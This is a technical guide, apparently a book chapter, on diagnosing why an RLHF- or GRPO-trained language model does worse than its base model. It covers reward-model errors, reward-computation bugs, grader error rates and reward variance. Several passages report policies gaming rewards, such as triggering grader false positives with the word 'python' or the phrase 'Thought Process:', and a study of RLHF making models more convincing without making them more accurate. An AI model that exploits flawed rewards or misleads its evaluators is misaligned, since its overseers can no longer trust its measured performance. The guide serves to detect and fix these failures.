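The answers to the 120 prompts where the fine-tuned model won are worth scoring too. If the reward model gives the fine-tuned answer the higher score on 100 of them, or 83%, it favours the fine-tuned model about equally often whether raters think its answer is better or worse. Some trait that the fine-tuned answers share, such as length, is probably raising their scores. If the figure were 30 out of 120, the reward model would be scoring the fine-tuned answers higher mainly where raters thought they were worse. Stiennon and colleagues saw something like this with an early reward model. Light optimisation improved the summaries, but under heavy optimisation the reward model's predictions became negatively correlated with human preferences.

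A count of 150 out of 200 doesn't mean that the reward model is wrong 75% of the time in general. Training has pushed the policy towards answers that score well, including those that score well by mistake, so the reward model's errors are overrepresented in this comparison. The reward model may still rank pairs of base-model answers quite accurately.

*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* gives evidence for this. Without collecting new labels, Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama retrained the reward model during the run on the same preference pairs, giving more weight to pairs that the current policy was more likely to produce. For a 1-billion-parameter summariser, the share of summaries that a larger reward model preferred to the reference summaries rose from 62.9% with ordinary PPO to 73.6%. The corrected reward model accounts for only part of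 this gain, because the method also measured the KL penalty from a more recent policy. In a single-seed comparison, that change alone produced about two-thirds of the gain.

*It Takes Two* (2024) describes a similar mismatch. The policy and the reward model each passed separate checks on new data, but the reward model could not reliably score many of the policy's answers. Removing the training data on which the two were mismatched improved the results.

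### Noise, ties and misleading averages

Raters make mistakes, so the fine-tuned answer will really have been better on some of the 200 prompts. In Stiennon and colleagues' summarisation project, researchers agreed with each other on 73% of comparisons. If their errors were independent, each was right about 84% of the time. With one such rater per prompt, about 32 of the 200 judgements would be wrong if the two models were equally good, and fewer if the base model were better. Even if the reward model were right on all 32, it would still have misranked 118 of the other 168. Rater error can't explain why the reward model disagreed with the raters on 150 of the 200 prompts, but it could explain disagreement on 110. Taking the majority of three raters would raise accuracy from 84% to about 93%.

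Small differences in score also deserve little weight. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a lead of 0.1 means that the reward model predicts a 52.5% chance that a rater would prefer that answer. Ng's rule counts exact ties against the scoring function. This makes sense for speech recognition, but less so for a program that gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, because many pairs will tie. A tie there shows only that the reward can't separate the two answers. Ties and near-ties are best reported separately.

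The averages also need error bars. In the earlier example, the penalised objective fell by 0.2. If the difference between the two models has a standard deviation of 2.2 across 400 prompts, the 95% confidence interval runs from −0.42 to +0.02, so the apparent loss could be due to chance. With 800 prompts, it would run from −0.35 to −0.05. Sampling several answers per prompt also helps, because a single answer may not be typical of the model that produced it.

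The fine-tuned model can have a higher average score than the base model even if it scores lower on most prompts. Suppose it scores 0.5 points lower on 90 prompts and 10 points higher on the other 10. Its average is then 0.55 points higher, although the base model wins on 90% of prompts. The increase comes entirely from those 10 prompts, so the engineer should read the fine-tuned model's answers to them first.

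A single prompt on which the base model scores higher is weak evidence that the optimiser is at fault. Beam search handles each sentence separately, but a policy uses the same weights for all prompts, so training can lower the score on some prompts while raising it more on others. Counting the prompts on which each model scores higher is therefore most useful for finding errors in the reward, and the average objective over the training prompts is a better test of the optimiser.

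*RewardBench 2* (2025) found that reward models slightly favour text from the language model they were built on. If the reward model and the policy share a base model, this bias may partly explain a narrow win for the base model. The engineer can check this quickly by scoring the answers again with a reward model from another family.

### Training prompts and held-out prompts

Fine-tuning optimised reward only on the training prompts, so scores on those prompts show whether the optimisation worked. If the fine-tuned model scores below the base model on them, the optimisation failed. If it scores higher on them but lower on new prompts, the optimisation worked but the policy overfit to the training prompts.

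The reward model could also be less accurate on unfamiliar prompts, which would make this comparison harder to interpret. LeVine, Pikus and colleagues (2023), in *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models*, found that unfamiliar responses affect a reward model more than unfamiliar prompts do. The change from base-model to fine-tuned answers is therefore the larger concern, and it occurs on both sets of prompts.

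### When the reward never measured the lost quality

This test assumes that the reward was meant to measure whatever got worse. Many reward models predict general human preference, which only partly overlaps with qualities such as mathematical correctness. In *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (2026), a reward model scored answers to GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. The scores of correct and incorrect answers overlapped substantially, and some correct answers scored lower than incorrect answers to the same problem.

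*Does RLHF Scale?* (2024) found that reward rose steadily during PPO training on more than 200,000 prompts, but performance on most reasoning tasks improved early and then levelled off. The researchers concluded that the reward was not strongly correlated with performance on these tasks.

If the fine-tuned model does worse than its base model on a mathematics benchmark, and the reward model scores the wrong answers higher than the correct ones, then the reward model is a poor measure of mathematical correctness. It may still accurately predict the preferences it was trained on.

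### When both parts are at fault

If raters preferred the base model, the worked example with rewards of 1.0 and 1.4 contains two failures. The reward model gave the worse model a higher average score, and the optimiser moved the policy 12 nats for a reward gain smaller than the penalty. Fixing only one of these failures may leave the fine-tuned model worse than its base.

A repaired optimiser may find bad answers with high rewards that the old one never reached, so it is worth scoring both models' outputs again after each fix. A similar problem occurs in machine translation, where researchers distinguish search errors, in which the system misses the highest-scoring translation, from model errors, in which a worse translation gets a higher score. *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors* (Stahlberg and Byrne, 2019) describes an exact search that always finds the highest-scoring translation.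 Ordinary beam search with 10 candidates had missed it for 57.7% of sentences. Switching to exact search cut the BLEU score, a measure of overlap with human translations, from 30.3 to 2.1, and for 51.8% of sentences the highest-scoring translation was empty. The search errors had been hiding a much worse fault in the scoring function.

Even if the fine-tuned model scores higher than the base model, the optimiser may still be at fault. *Reproducing and Dissecting Denoising Language Models for Speech Recognition* (2025) counted a search error whenever the correct transcript had a higher probability than the system's output. That happened in at most 1% of cases, and errors in the scoring model were far more common. But according to the paper, this method misses some search errors because the highest possible score for a given recording is unknown. Similarly, a fine-tuned model can earn a higher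 reward than the base model and still fall far short of the best achievable policy.

When reward variance is low, which Razin and colleagues linked to slow training, the base and fine-tuned models end up with nearly equal rewards. A small lead for the base model may then look like a failure of the optimiser. Changing the optimiser's settings may do little, since the remedy may be to change the reward's scale or the choice of prompts. Nearly equal scores can also have simpler causes. Verma describes runs in which the updated weights never reached the software that generates answers, so the reward curve stayed flat without any error message.

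### Reading the result

The table assumes that raters prefer the base model's answers overall and that the differences are larger than chance.

| Result | Likely explanation | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| The fine-tuned model has the higher reward, even after the KL penalty | The reward favours worse answers and the optimiser followed it | Check how the code computes the reward, then inspect the reward model |
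| The fine-tuned model has the higher reward, but a lower one after the penalty | The reward favours worse answers, and the policy moved too far for the gain | Check the reward, the KL penalty and the learning rate |
| The base model has the higher reward on training prompts | The optimisation failed | Check the training loop |
| The fine-tuned model has the higher reward on training prompts but not on new ones | The policy overfit to its training prompts | Try an earlier checkpoint or more varied prompts |
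| The two models have nearly equal rewards | The weights didn't update, or the reward barely separates the policy's answers | Confirm that the weights changed, then measure reward variance |
| The fine-tuned model has the higher average, but the base model wins on most prompts | A few extreme scores dominate the average | Read the highest-scoring answers |
| The reward model favours fine-tuned answers whether raters like them or not | The score depends on a trait that those answers share | Compare length, format and tone |
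| The drop appears only on a skill that the reward doesn't cover | The objective left that skill unprotected | Add a reward or training data for it |

If the evidence is mixed, it makes sense to check the reward before the optimiser. Verma calls the reward the most under-suspected cause of failure and says the optimiser is rarely the problem. Verma's book describes one run in which the reward climbed for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell. That judgement comes from one practitioner's runs with rewards computed by a program. A learned reward model can go wrong in more ways, but so can PPO with a separate value model.

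A reward model can also score worse answers higher because its input lacks the text needed to check them. The study of "unintended sophistry" reported that RLHF had made models more convincing without making them better at the task. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the Evidence in Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans*, reran its question-answering experiment and at first got a similar result, with reward rising while accuracy fell slightly. They then found that the training code cut each story to a few hundred tokens, usually too few to answer the question, and that the reward model was not given the story at all. They switched to a model that could handle longer texts, gave the full story to both the policy and the reward model, and let the policy reason before answering. Reward and accuracy then rose together. When they shortened the stories again and withheld them from the reward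 model, keeping the other changes, accuracy ended much lower than with the full text. It still did not fall as reward rose, so the missing text was only part of the explanation. The original researchers replied that such cuts are common and that they had withheld the story from the reward model on purpose, to imitate raters who have no time to read it. Even so, more preference labels would not have helped the reward model, because it would still have lacked the text it needed to check the answers.

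## Checking that the reward is computed correctly

A sound reward model can still deliver bad rewards if the surrounding code formats its input wrongly, reads the wrong output or flips a sign. Such bugs also make comparisons between the base and fine-tuned models' rewards misleading. For example, if the training code flips the sign, it scores the fine-tuned model's bad answers higher than the base model's answers, so the reward model looks faulty. A separate script with the right sign scores the base model's answers higher, which makes the optimiser look faulty instead. Both conclusions are wrong, but the disagreement between the two sets of scores exposes the bug.

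### The reproduction test

An engineer can look for such disagreements directly:

1. Take several hundred preference pairs on which the reward model has a published accuracy, meaning the share of pairs in which the chosen answer scores higher.
2. Score them offline with the reward model developer's own script, one text at a time, and store the scores.
3. Send the same texts through the training loop's reward function, at the run's usual batch size, and log the scores.
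4. Compare the two sets score by score, then compare the accuracy with the published figure.

If the offline accuracy matches the published one but the training loop returns different scores, the bug is in the loop. If the two sets of scores agree but the accuracy differs from the published one, the likely causes are the checkpoint, the output head, the chat template or a different set of pairs. Accuracy can depend heavily on the pairs. A 1-billion-parameter reward model that Huang and colleagues trained was right on 51% of one batch of validation pairs and 77% of another. The stored scores also make a good automatic test for later changes to the code.

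Interconnects' *A case study in reproducibility of evaluation with RewardBench* describes how a user of RewardBench, a benchmark and software tool for reward models, scored the same pairs at batch sizes of 1, 2 and 3 and got accuracies of 42.9%, 47.6% and 48.0%. When the maintainers reran the comparison, increasing the batch size from 1 to 5 raised the number of correctly ranked pairs from 425 to 470 out of 985. The average gap between chosen and rejected scores hardly changed (−0.0865 and −0.0867), so comparing averages would have missed the effect of batch size.

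The maintainers then turned off truncation and padded texts on the left, which cut the variation to about one percentage point. They consider an error of 1–3% unavoidable. Their strongest model varied by 1.1 points, about as much as the weaker ones, although they had expected reward models with a wide gap between chosen and rejected scores to be more stable.

When the test fails, these checks narrow down the cause:

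| Fault | Symptom | One-step test |
|---|---|---|
| Flipped sign | Accuracy is 100% minus the published figure | Score a good and a terrible answer typed by hand |
| Wrong template or tokenizer | Scores shift, sometimes with little change in accuracy | Decode the reward model's input with its own tokenizer and read it |
| Wrong output head | Accuracy is near 50%, or scores change each time the model loads | Print the output's shape, then load the model twice and score one text |
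| Score read at the wrong token | Scores are unexpectedly low | Print the outputs at the last five tokens and mark the one the code returns |
| Missing end-of-sequence token | Only long responses get odd scores | Count inputs whose last real token is something else |
| Padding or batching | A text's score depends on its neighbours | Score a text alone, then beside a much longer one |
| Low precision | Many scores tie exactly | Rescore in 32-bit precision |
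| Missing values | The histogram has a spike at exactly zero | Compare the number of zeros with the number of failed calls |

### Signs, templates and output heads

*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler et al., 2019) describes the best-known sign error, which comes from early work on RLHF. The researchers were training a model to continue book excerpts in a positive and happy way, but a code change flipped the sign of the reward. This would usually have produced incoherent text, but the bug also flipped the sign of the KL penalty, so the model kept writing natural language while it sought the lowest ratings. Fluent output is therefore no evidence that the sign is correct. Raters had been told to rate sexually explicit text very low, so the model soon wrote nothing else, however innocent the opening. The researchers were asleep and noticed only after training had finished.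 They suggested giving raters a way to stop a run, like the Andon cord that Toyota workers can pull to halt production.

If the data loader swaps the chosen and rejected answers in both the training and validation sets, the reward model learns to prefer bad answers but still gets a high validation accuracy. Scoring hand-typed pairs reveals the swap because they bypass the loader. If only one of several merged datasets has swapped labels, overall accuracy falls without showing which dataset is responsible, so it helps to measure accuracy on each dataset separately.

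A wrong chat template can change scores without lowering accuracy. In one of the RewardBench tests, it lowered the average score of chosen answers from 3.61 to 2.68 and that of rejected answers from 3.77 to 2.77, while accuracy rose from 45% to 47%. The model tested predicts harm rather than helpfulness, so its accuracy on these pairs was poor even with the correct template. Even a single space can matter, because tokenizers often encode a word differently after a space. Huang and colleagues put a space before every summary and none at the end of the prompt. A larger error occurs if the training loop passes the policy's token numbers to a reward model with a different vocabulary, where the same numbers stand for unrelated words.

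Many reward models use a Hugging Face class for classifying text, which returns one number per category. An ordinary reward model needs one output, but Interconnects reports that many public reward models have more. Some have several on purpose, to score different qualities, and the calling code must then combine them correctly. TRL, Hugging Face's training library, now sets the number of outputs to one automatically, according to the *reward trainer* page of its documentation. The page also says that users of LoRA, a method that trains small added matrices instead of all the weights, should save the score head explicitly. Otherwise, the head loads with random weights.

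### Reading the score at the end of the response

A reward model produces an output at every token, but its training normally uses only the output at the end-of-sequence token, which marks the end of a response, so the other outputs have no defined meaning. In one example from Huang and colleagues, a summary ended with "leave me alone?" The outputs were −4.63, −3.93 and −1.83 for the three words, 0.24 for the question mark and 0.65 for the end-of-sequence token. Code that reads two tokens too early would return −1.83 instead of 0.65.

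Their code finds the right token by locating the first padding token and stepping back one. If the end-of-sequence token doubles as padding, the search stops one token early and returns 0.24. Huang and colleagues recommend a separate padding token partly because supervised fine-tuning ignores padding, so a model whose end-of-sequence token counts as padding never learns to stop. TRL's reward trainer still uses the end-of-sequence token for padding when the tokenizer has no padding token, so this is worth checking in current code.

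Truncation can remove the end marker as well. The RewardBench maintainers found a tokenizer that cut long inputs on the right and didn't add the marker, even with the setting for adding it turned on. This kind of bug makes the reward model score long answers at an arbitrary word mid-sentence, but doesn't affect short answers.

A response that reaches the generation limit has no end marker. Ziegler and colleagues gave a fixed reward of −1 to continuations without a full stop in the required place. Huang and colleagues describe a similar rule for a missing end-of-sequence token. Since the zero point of a reward model's scores is arbitrary, they first shifted the scores so that human-written summaries averaged zero. Even then, the fixed value can be higher than the score of a complete response. For one Reddit post, their 6.9-billion-parameter reward model gave −3.4 to a complete summary from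 the supervised model and −1.7 to the human-written one, so a fixed reward of −1 would have ranked an unfinished summary above both.

TRL's method, described in Hugging Face's *PPO Trainer*, subtracts a constant from the score instead. This works whatever the zero point is, but the original score still comes from a token that the reward model was never trained to score. TRL also logs the number of end-of-sequence tokens, and a falling count means the policy is finishing fewer responses.

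The scale of the scores matters as well as their zero point, because halving every score has the same effect on the best policy as doubling the KL coefficient $\beta$. Huang and colleagues also tested reward whitening, which divides the rewards in each batch by their standard deviation. Whitening produced shorter summaries, which the judge preferred less often.

PPO then has to attach the score to the last generated token. Lambert's *Lecture 4* lists a silent bug that puts the score in the last column of the batch instead. Shorter responses have only padding there, so they can lose their score. If most scores are positive, the bug favours responses that fill the whole length. To check for it, an engineer can print the per-token rewards of one short response. Their sum over the real tokens should equal the score minus the KL penalty.

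### Batching, precision and missing values

The RewardBench maintainers scored five identical copies of a text in one batch with a DeBERTa model, an older type of language model. The scores ranged from −1.98 to −2.74, with no error message. A correct model gave every copy −1.1133. Switching between left and right padding made a harmless difference in Huang and colleagues' largest reward model, changing its average score by only 0.0005. Identical texts can also score differently if the code leaves on dropout, a training technique that randomly disables parts of a network.

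Low precision can erase small differences between response scores. Many runs use bfloat16, a 16-bit number format that can represent only multiples of 1/32 between 4 and 8. Suppose four responses to a prompt should score 4.00, 4.01, 4.02 and 4.03. After rounding, the first two score 4.00 and the last two 4.03. GRPO turns these into advantages of −1, −1, 1 and 1, so the second and third responses get opposite updates although they are almost equally good. With slightly closer scores, all four could tie and produce no update. Computing the final score layer in 32-bit precision avoids rounding in that layer, but doesn't remove errors from earlier layers.

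Many programs record a failed reward call as a score of zero, which can distort training. Suppose three responses score −3.1, −3.0 and −2.9, and the reward server times out on a fourth, which is recorded as zero. GRPO then gives the unscored response an advantage of 1.73 and the other three negative advantages. If typical scores were positive, the same zero would heavily penalize the unscored response. The code should mark the score as missing, leave the response out of the update and report how often this happens.

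*Where the Verifier Fails* (Xin, 2026) shows why a checker's failures to return a verdict should be counted separately from its rejections. One program for checking mathematical answers returned a verdict on only 87.3% of correct answers, but it accepted every one it judged. Its apparent rejections were all crashes, which a looser definition of a correct answer would not have fixed. Responses that reach the length limit before giving an answer are a related case. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, reports that leaving these responses out of the training update helps when the limit is short but not when it is long.

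### Errors in program-based rewards

A program that marks answers right or wrong can make two kinds of error. A false negative rejects a correct answer, and a false positive accepts a wrong one. Let $r^*$ be 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, $\tilde r$ the reward that the grader gives, $\rho^-$ the share of correct answers that it rejects and $\rho^+$ the share of wrong answers that it accepts. If the errors are otherwise random, the average reward is

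$$\mathbb{E}[\tilde r \mid r^*] = \rho^+ + (1 - \rho^+ - \rho^-)\, r^*$$

Subtracting the group's average removes the first term, so the errors multiply the learning signal by $J = 1 - \rho^+ - \rho^-$. GRPO also divides by the standard deviation, which adds another factor. Gupta and Joshi cite a test on the MATH-500 benchmark in which a rule-based checker had 10.4% false negatives and no false positives, so $J$ was 0.90. A language model judge had 16.2% false negatives and 33.6% false positives, so $J$ was 0.50. If the reward's sign is flipped, $J$ is −1 and training favours wrong answers.

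Random reward errors mostly slow learning. In one experiment from the survey, researchers flipped the rewards for 40% of the questions, and a Qwen model still rose from 4.8% to 72.0% on MATH-500, compared with 75.9% without the flips. A Llama model collapsed with 30% flipped, so tolerance for these errors depends on the model.

Rule-based graders' errors are mostly false negatives, meaning correct answers marked wrong. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng et al., 2025) tested three popular graders and found that over 99% of the answers they accepted were correct, but that they recognised only 86% of correct answers on average and 78% on a harder dataset. Training a 7-billion-parameter model with one of these graders still raised its average score on six benchmarks from 41.0 to 55.0, or to 57.3 when a small language model reviewed the rejected answers. False negatives therefore limited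 the improvement, but they are a weak explanation for a model that ends up worse than its base.

*TinyV* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025) examined 226,000 responses that a rule-based checker had rejected. Two language models both classified 38.5% of them as correct, and a manual review of 200 such cases confirmed 199. The most common cause of these wrong rejections was ordinary words in the answer, followed by formatting and notation. Early in a GRPO run, the checker found no correct response for 50% of prompts, when the true figure was 35%. The difference came from prompts that the model could have learned from but that gave it no reward signal.

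Xin tested four checkers on rewritten answers that were mathematically identical to the reference answer, and the checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of them. With one library's default settings, whitespace and punctuation caused 93% of the failures, and adding a full stop after the answer could be enough to make it fail. Real responses contain such variations at different rates from the test answers, so these figures don't measure how often a checker rejects correct answers in an actual run. An engineer can still use the method as a quick test by giving the grader its own reference answers, first unchanged, then with a full stop or a line break added, then in another form, such as 2/4 for 1/2. When the reward stays at zero, the answer extractor is one of the first things to check, as Verma also advises.

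False positives can do more damage, because the policy may learn to trigger them. Xin found one checker that accepted any answer within 0.01% of the reference, so it accepted every off-by-one answer when the reference was 10,000 or more. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which a grader wrongly rewarded responses containing the word "python". The trained model's accuracy was 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under a clean grader. Language-model judges have similar weaknesses, and in one run 94% of the policy's outputs became the phrase "Thought Process:". Another study in the survey found that judges that were at most 81% accurate made a policy worse than it was before training, while judges that were at least 92% accurate improved it.

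A response can also reach the correct answer through bad reasoning. Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *FAPO*, used a language model to check correct responses from three models and found flawed reasoning, such as guessing or skipped steps, in 20–40% of them. When they trained one of these models, the share of correct responses with flawed reasoning stayed near 30% even as accuracy rose. Treating these responses as wrong slowed early progress but led to higher accuracy on the 2024 AIME competition. Their final method gives 1 for a fully correct response, 0 for a correct answer with flawed reasoning and −1 for a wrong answer. The figures depend on the judge, and several models they tested as judges flagged trivial faults such as unsimplified fractions. Flawed reasoning is a more plausible cause of the drop if people read the model's explanations during evaluation than if the evaluation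 checks only final answers.

The most direct way to measure these errors is to check a sample of the grader's decisions on the policy's own outputs. *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026) describes such an audit of checking programs written by another AI model. The audit found that 99 of 101 accepted outputs were valid and 74 of 76 rejected outputs were invalid. With a sample this small, the true share of bad outputs among those accepted could be as high as 7%. Gupta and Joshi recommend measuring both error rates at the start and end of training, because the policy's outputs change. If false positives are more common by the end, the policy may have learned to exploit the grader.

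## Inspecting the reward model's scores: extreme cases, spread and biases

The reward model may have learned the wrong thing, so its scores can be poor even when the code that computes the reward is correct. An engineer can check for this before paying for new human ratings. Most of the checks need only one dataset containing a few hundred training prompts, about ten base-model answers to each, and the reward model's score for every answer.

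### Checks from practitioner guides

Hugging Face's *Training FAQ* for the TRL library suggests inspecting the reward model when the reward doesn't improve during training, by scoring some extreme cases, looking at the distribution of the dataset, and checking whether the prompt dominates the score. This advice comes from an older edition of the page, written for PPO. The index of the current documentation, Hugging Face's *TRL*, still lists a training FAQ but now marks the PPO trainer as experimental and the GRPO trainer as a regular feature.

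Other guides recommend overlapping checks. Fireworks AI's *monitor training* tells users to confirm early on that high-reward outputs are good and low-reward ones are bad. AWS's *Monitoring RFT training* suggests tracking the share of responses with high, medium and low rewards. Reading outputs and watching the reward distribution are therefore common practice, while the prompt check is less common. The advice is based on experience, and there is no agreed pass mark.

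An engineer can test the reward model on extreme cases. In Hugging Face's example, a model is trained to write positive text, so simple positive and negative sentences should get clearly different rewards. For a chat model, the engineer can compare the score of a good answer with the scores of an empty answer, a single word repeated fifty times, a row of emojis, and a good answer to a different prompt. If the answer to the wrong prompt scores almost as well as the right one, the reward depends on style and not on whether the response answers the question.

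Getting extreme cases wrong is strong evidence that a reward model is faulty, but a model that gets them right has shown only weak evidence of being good. A three-point lead means a predicted 95% chance that a rater prefers the higher-scoring answer, while two answers from the same policy might differ by only 0.6 points, which means a 65% chance. Training consists mostly of these close comparisons, and a reward model that gets every extreme case right may still do little better than chance on the close ones.

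The distribution check works best with the scores split by source. Two peaks in the histogram may represent two languages, or refusals and ordinary answers. If one source of prompts has much higher scores than another, the next step is to measure how much of the spread comes from the prompts.

### How much of the score depends on the prompt

The total variance of the scores is the sum of two parts:

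$$\mathrm{Var}(r) = \mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathrm{Var}(r \mid x)\big] + \mathrm{Var}_x\big(\mathbb{E}[r \mid x]\big)$$

The variance of the reward model's scores has two parts. The first is the variance among answers to the same prompt, averaged over prompts, and the second is the variance of the prompts' average scores. Suppose the total is 4.0 and the within-prompt part is 0.2. Differences between prompts then account for 3.8, or 95% of the variance, and the policy can influence only the remaining 5%. The standard deviation is 2.0 across all answers but only 0.45 among answers to one prompt.

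Large differences in average score between prompts are not a defect in themselves. Preference training doesn't determine each prompt's average score, and that average doesn't affect which policy is best, because the policy doesn't influence which prompts it receives.

It can make training noisier, though. Suppose the algorithm subtracts one overall average from every score. An answer that scores 0.45 above its prompt's average, on a prompt 1.95 below the overall average, gets an advantage of −1.5. The update makes this better-than-usual answer less likely. The error cancels over many samples, because for any number $b(x)$ that depends only on the prompt,

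$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[b(x)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big] = b(x)\, \nabla_\theta \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = 0$$

The sum of the probabilities is always one, so its gradient is zero. However, the gradient estimate is noisier. With a variance of 4.0 instead of 0.2, the run needs roughly 20 times as many samples to estimate the gradient equally precisely.

Subtracting each prompt's average score removes this noise. GRPO already does this, as does RLOO, a similar algorithm that compares each answer's score with the average of the others in its group. Hugging Face suggests subtracting the reward model's score for the prompt alone. This has no effect in GRPO, because the same number is subtracted from every score in the group and cancels out. In PPO it may help early on, before the value model has learned which prompts get high scores. But the reward model wasn't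 trained to score prompts without answers, so subtracting the average score of several sampled answers is safer.

Subtraction doesn't increase the within-prompt variance, which is still 0.2. If the code also divides all scores by the overall standard deviation, the within-prompt standard deviation shrinks from 0.45 to 0.22, and the KL penalty becomes twice as strong relative to the reward differences. Some of that small spread may be noise. The engineer can check by making harmless changes to the answers, such as adding a line break or rewording a phrase, and scoring them again. If the scores change by 0.4, most of the differences between answers mean very little.

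### Reward variance and the speed of training

Razin and colleagues studied what happens when the within-prompt spread is small. They define the reward variance for a prompt $x$ as

$$\mathrm{Var}_{y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x, y)\big] = \tfrac{1}{2}\, \mathbb{E}_{y, y' \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\Big[\big(r(x, y) - r(x, y')\big)^2\Big]$$

The right-hand side is half the average squared difference between the scores of two independently sampled answers. It depends on the policy as well as the reward model, because answers that the policy is unlikely to give contribute little to the average. It also depends on how far apart the scores are, while ranking accuracy depends only on their order.

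Low variance slows training because it limits the gradient of the average reward. A prompt's average reward $\bar r$ can be subtracted without changing the gradient, so

$$\big\|\nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}[r]\big\| = \big\|\mathbb{E}\big[(r - \bar r)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta\big]\big\| \leq \sqrt{\mathrm{Var}[r]}\; \sqrt{\mathbb{E}\,\|\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta\|^2}$$

When the scores are nearly equal, a small change to the policy's weights barely changes the expected reward. The researchers prove that the small initial gradient doesn't grow quickly, because the higher derivatives are small too. The time needed to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to the average variance of the scores to the power −1/3, so cutting the variance by a factor of 1,000 raises this minimum time tenfold. The bound applies to the gold reward as well as the proxy, but it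 assumes exact gradients and very small steps.

A related proof shows that training on an inaccurate reward model can improve a policy faster than training on a perfectly accurate one. In the proof, the accurate model ranks every answer correctly, but its scores differ only slightly. The inaccurate model ranks almost all the answers wrongly but scores one good answer far above the rest, so training quickly makes that answer more likely, which is enough to raise true quality. The proof applies to a simplified policy with a separate adjustable weight for every answer.

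To test the theory, the researchers fine-tuned Pythia-2.8B, a language model with 2.8 billion parameters, on example answers and then trained it with RLOO. A strong existing reward model, ArmoRM, supplied the gold reward. They trained five reward models on preference pairs that ArmoRM had labelled, varying the share of prompts whose pairs came from the policy itself. The remaining pairs came from UltraFeedback, a public dataset. They made a further reward model by multiplying the gold reward by 0.001 on half of the training prompts, which keeps every ranking correct but almost erases the differences. They measured each reward on ten answers to each of 500 prompts:

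| Reward used for training | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's answers | Accuracy on UltraFeedback answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% of prompts with the policy's own pairs | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| 75% | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| 50% | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 25% | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| 0% | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Gold reward with differences reduced | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| Gold reward | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

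Training with the perfectly accurate, low-variance reward raised the gold reward much more slowly than training with the less accurate reward models. In the first couple of epochs, training with one of the learned reward models worked better than training with the gold reward itself. That advantage disappeared with longer training, as the gold reward levelled off sooner under a learned reward model and sometimes fell. Policies trained with accurate reward models also reached a given gold reward with a smaller KL divergence from the starting policy.

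The researchers scaled each reward so that its variance over all 5,000 answers was 1, so the figures in the variance column are also the within-prompt shares of total variance. The example with variances of 4.0 and 0.2 has a share of 0.05, less than half that of the slow reward model. This comparison is rough, because a more varied set of prompts would lower the share even if the reward model stayed the same.

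Reward variance had a correlation of 0.98 with the gain in training reward after one epoch. Its correlation with the gain in gold reward was 0.83, but only 0.26 to 0.41 in four further experiments with a 1-billion-parameter model. Each correlation was calculated from only a handful of reward models. In the weakest case, the learned reward models all had similar variances, so variance was of little use for predicting the gain.

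Experiments with public reward models show why high variance is not enough. Training Pythia-2.8B with RM-Gemma-2B, which had the highest variance of the four reward models (0.540), raised that reward model's score by 0.583 but the gold reward by only 0.094. Training with GRM-Llama-3.2-3B, which had a slightly lower variance (0.518), raised its score by half as much but the gold reward by 0.167. A high-variance reward model that is often wrong quickly moves the policy in a bad direction, so it is more likely to leave the model worse than its base.

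The variance of a reward model's scores also depends on the starting checkpoint. One reward model had a variance of 0.500 for a 1-billion-parameter Llama model that the researchers had fine-tuned on example answers, but 0.261 for the official instruction-tuned version. The gold reward rose by 0.280 for the first model and 0.105 for the second. An engineer who starts from an instruction-tuned model should therefore measure the variance on that model's answers rather than rely on results from another model.

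Multiplying all scores by ten would raise the variance a hundredfold, but in preliminary tests such scaling didn't change the trends. When scores are close together, sampling noise dominates the estimated gradient, and scaling enlarges the noise too. The researchers suggest sampling more answers per prompt or training the reward model to put larger gaps between good and bad answers, but they don't determine which works best.

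### Groups with equal rewards in GRPO

The extreme case of low variance is a GRPO group with equal rewards, which leaves only the KL penalty, if the run has one, to change the policy. With a pass-or-fail reward and a success rate of $p$ per answer, the chance that all $G$ answers in a group get the same reward is

$$p^G + (1 - p)^G$$

In a group of eight responses, the chance that all succeed or all fail is under 1% when the policy succeeds half the time, 43% when it succeeds 90% of the time, and 85% when it succeeds 2% of the time. Doubling the group size lowers the 43% to 19% but the 85% only to 72%, so when prompts are very hard, changing them is usually better than enlarging the group. AReaL's *Diagnosing RL Performance*, a guide to another training library, describes a filter that selects prompts of suitable difficulty during the run.

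TRL logs the share of samples in groups whose rewards are all equal as `frac_reward_zero_std`. verl-omni's *Training Metrics* treats a value that stays above 0.5 as a sign that rewards have saturated or that the tasks have the wrong difficulty. That guide covers diffusion models, which usually generate images, so the threshold is only a rule of thumb for language models. The guide also recommends watching the average standard deviation of rewards within groups, because it usually falls before `frac_reward_zero_std` jumps.

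With a learned reward model, the average standard deviation is more useful than the share of groups with equal scores. Such a model rarely gives two different answers the same score, so that share can stay at zero while the scores become almost indistinguishable. GRPO can make this harder to notice because it divides by the group's standard deviation. Scores of 1.000, 1.001, 1.001 and 1.002 produce the same advantages as scores of 1, 2, 2 and 3. The updates stay large but may follow noise in the reward model. Hugging Face's *GRPO Trainer* describes settings that turn off this division or use the standard deviation of the whole batch instead, so that groups with tiny differences get small updates.

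The logged standard deviation is easy to misread because libraries compute it differently. The current TRL metric `reward_std` covers the full batch, so it includes differences between prompts. Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* for an older version defined `reward_std` as the average within groups, and Swift, another training library, still averages within groups. For the example with variances of 4.0 and 0.2, the full-batch number would be about 2.0 and the group average at most 0.45. If the answers to each prompt all came to have the same score, the full-batch number would fall only to 1.95, which an engineer watching it would not notice.

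### Length bias

Even well-spread scores are harmful if the spread comes from the wrong trait. The most familiar example is response length. walkinglabs' *Reinforcement Learning Training Debug Guide* advises suspecting a length preference when the reward rises, evaluation scores stay flat and responses keep getting longer.

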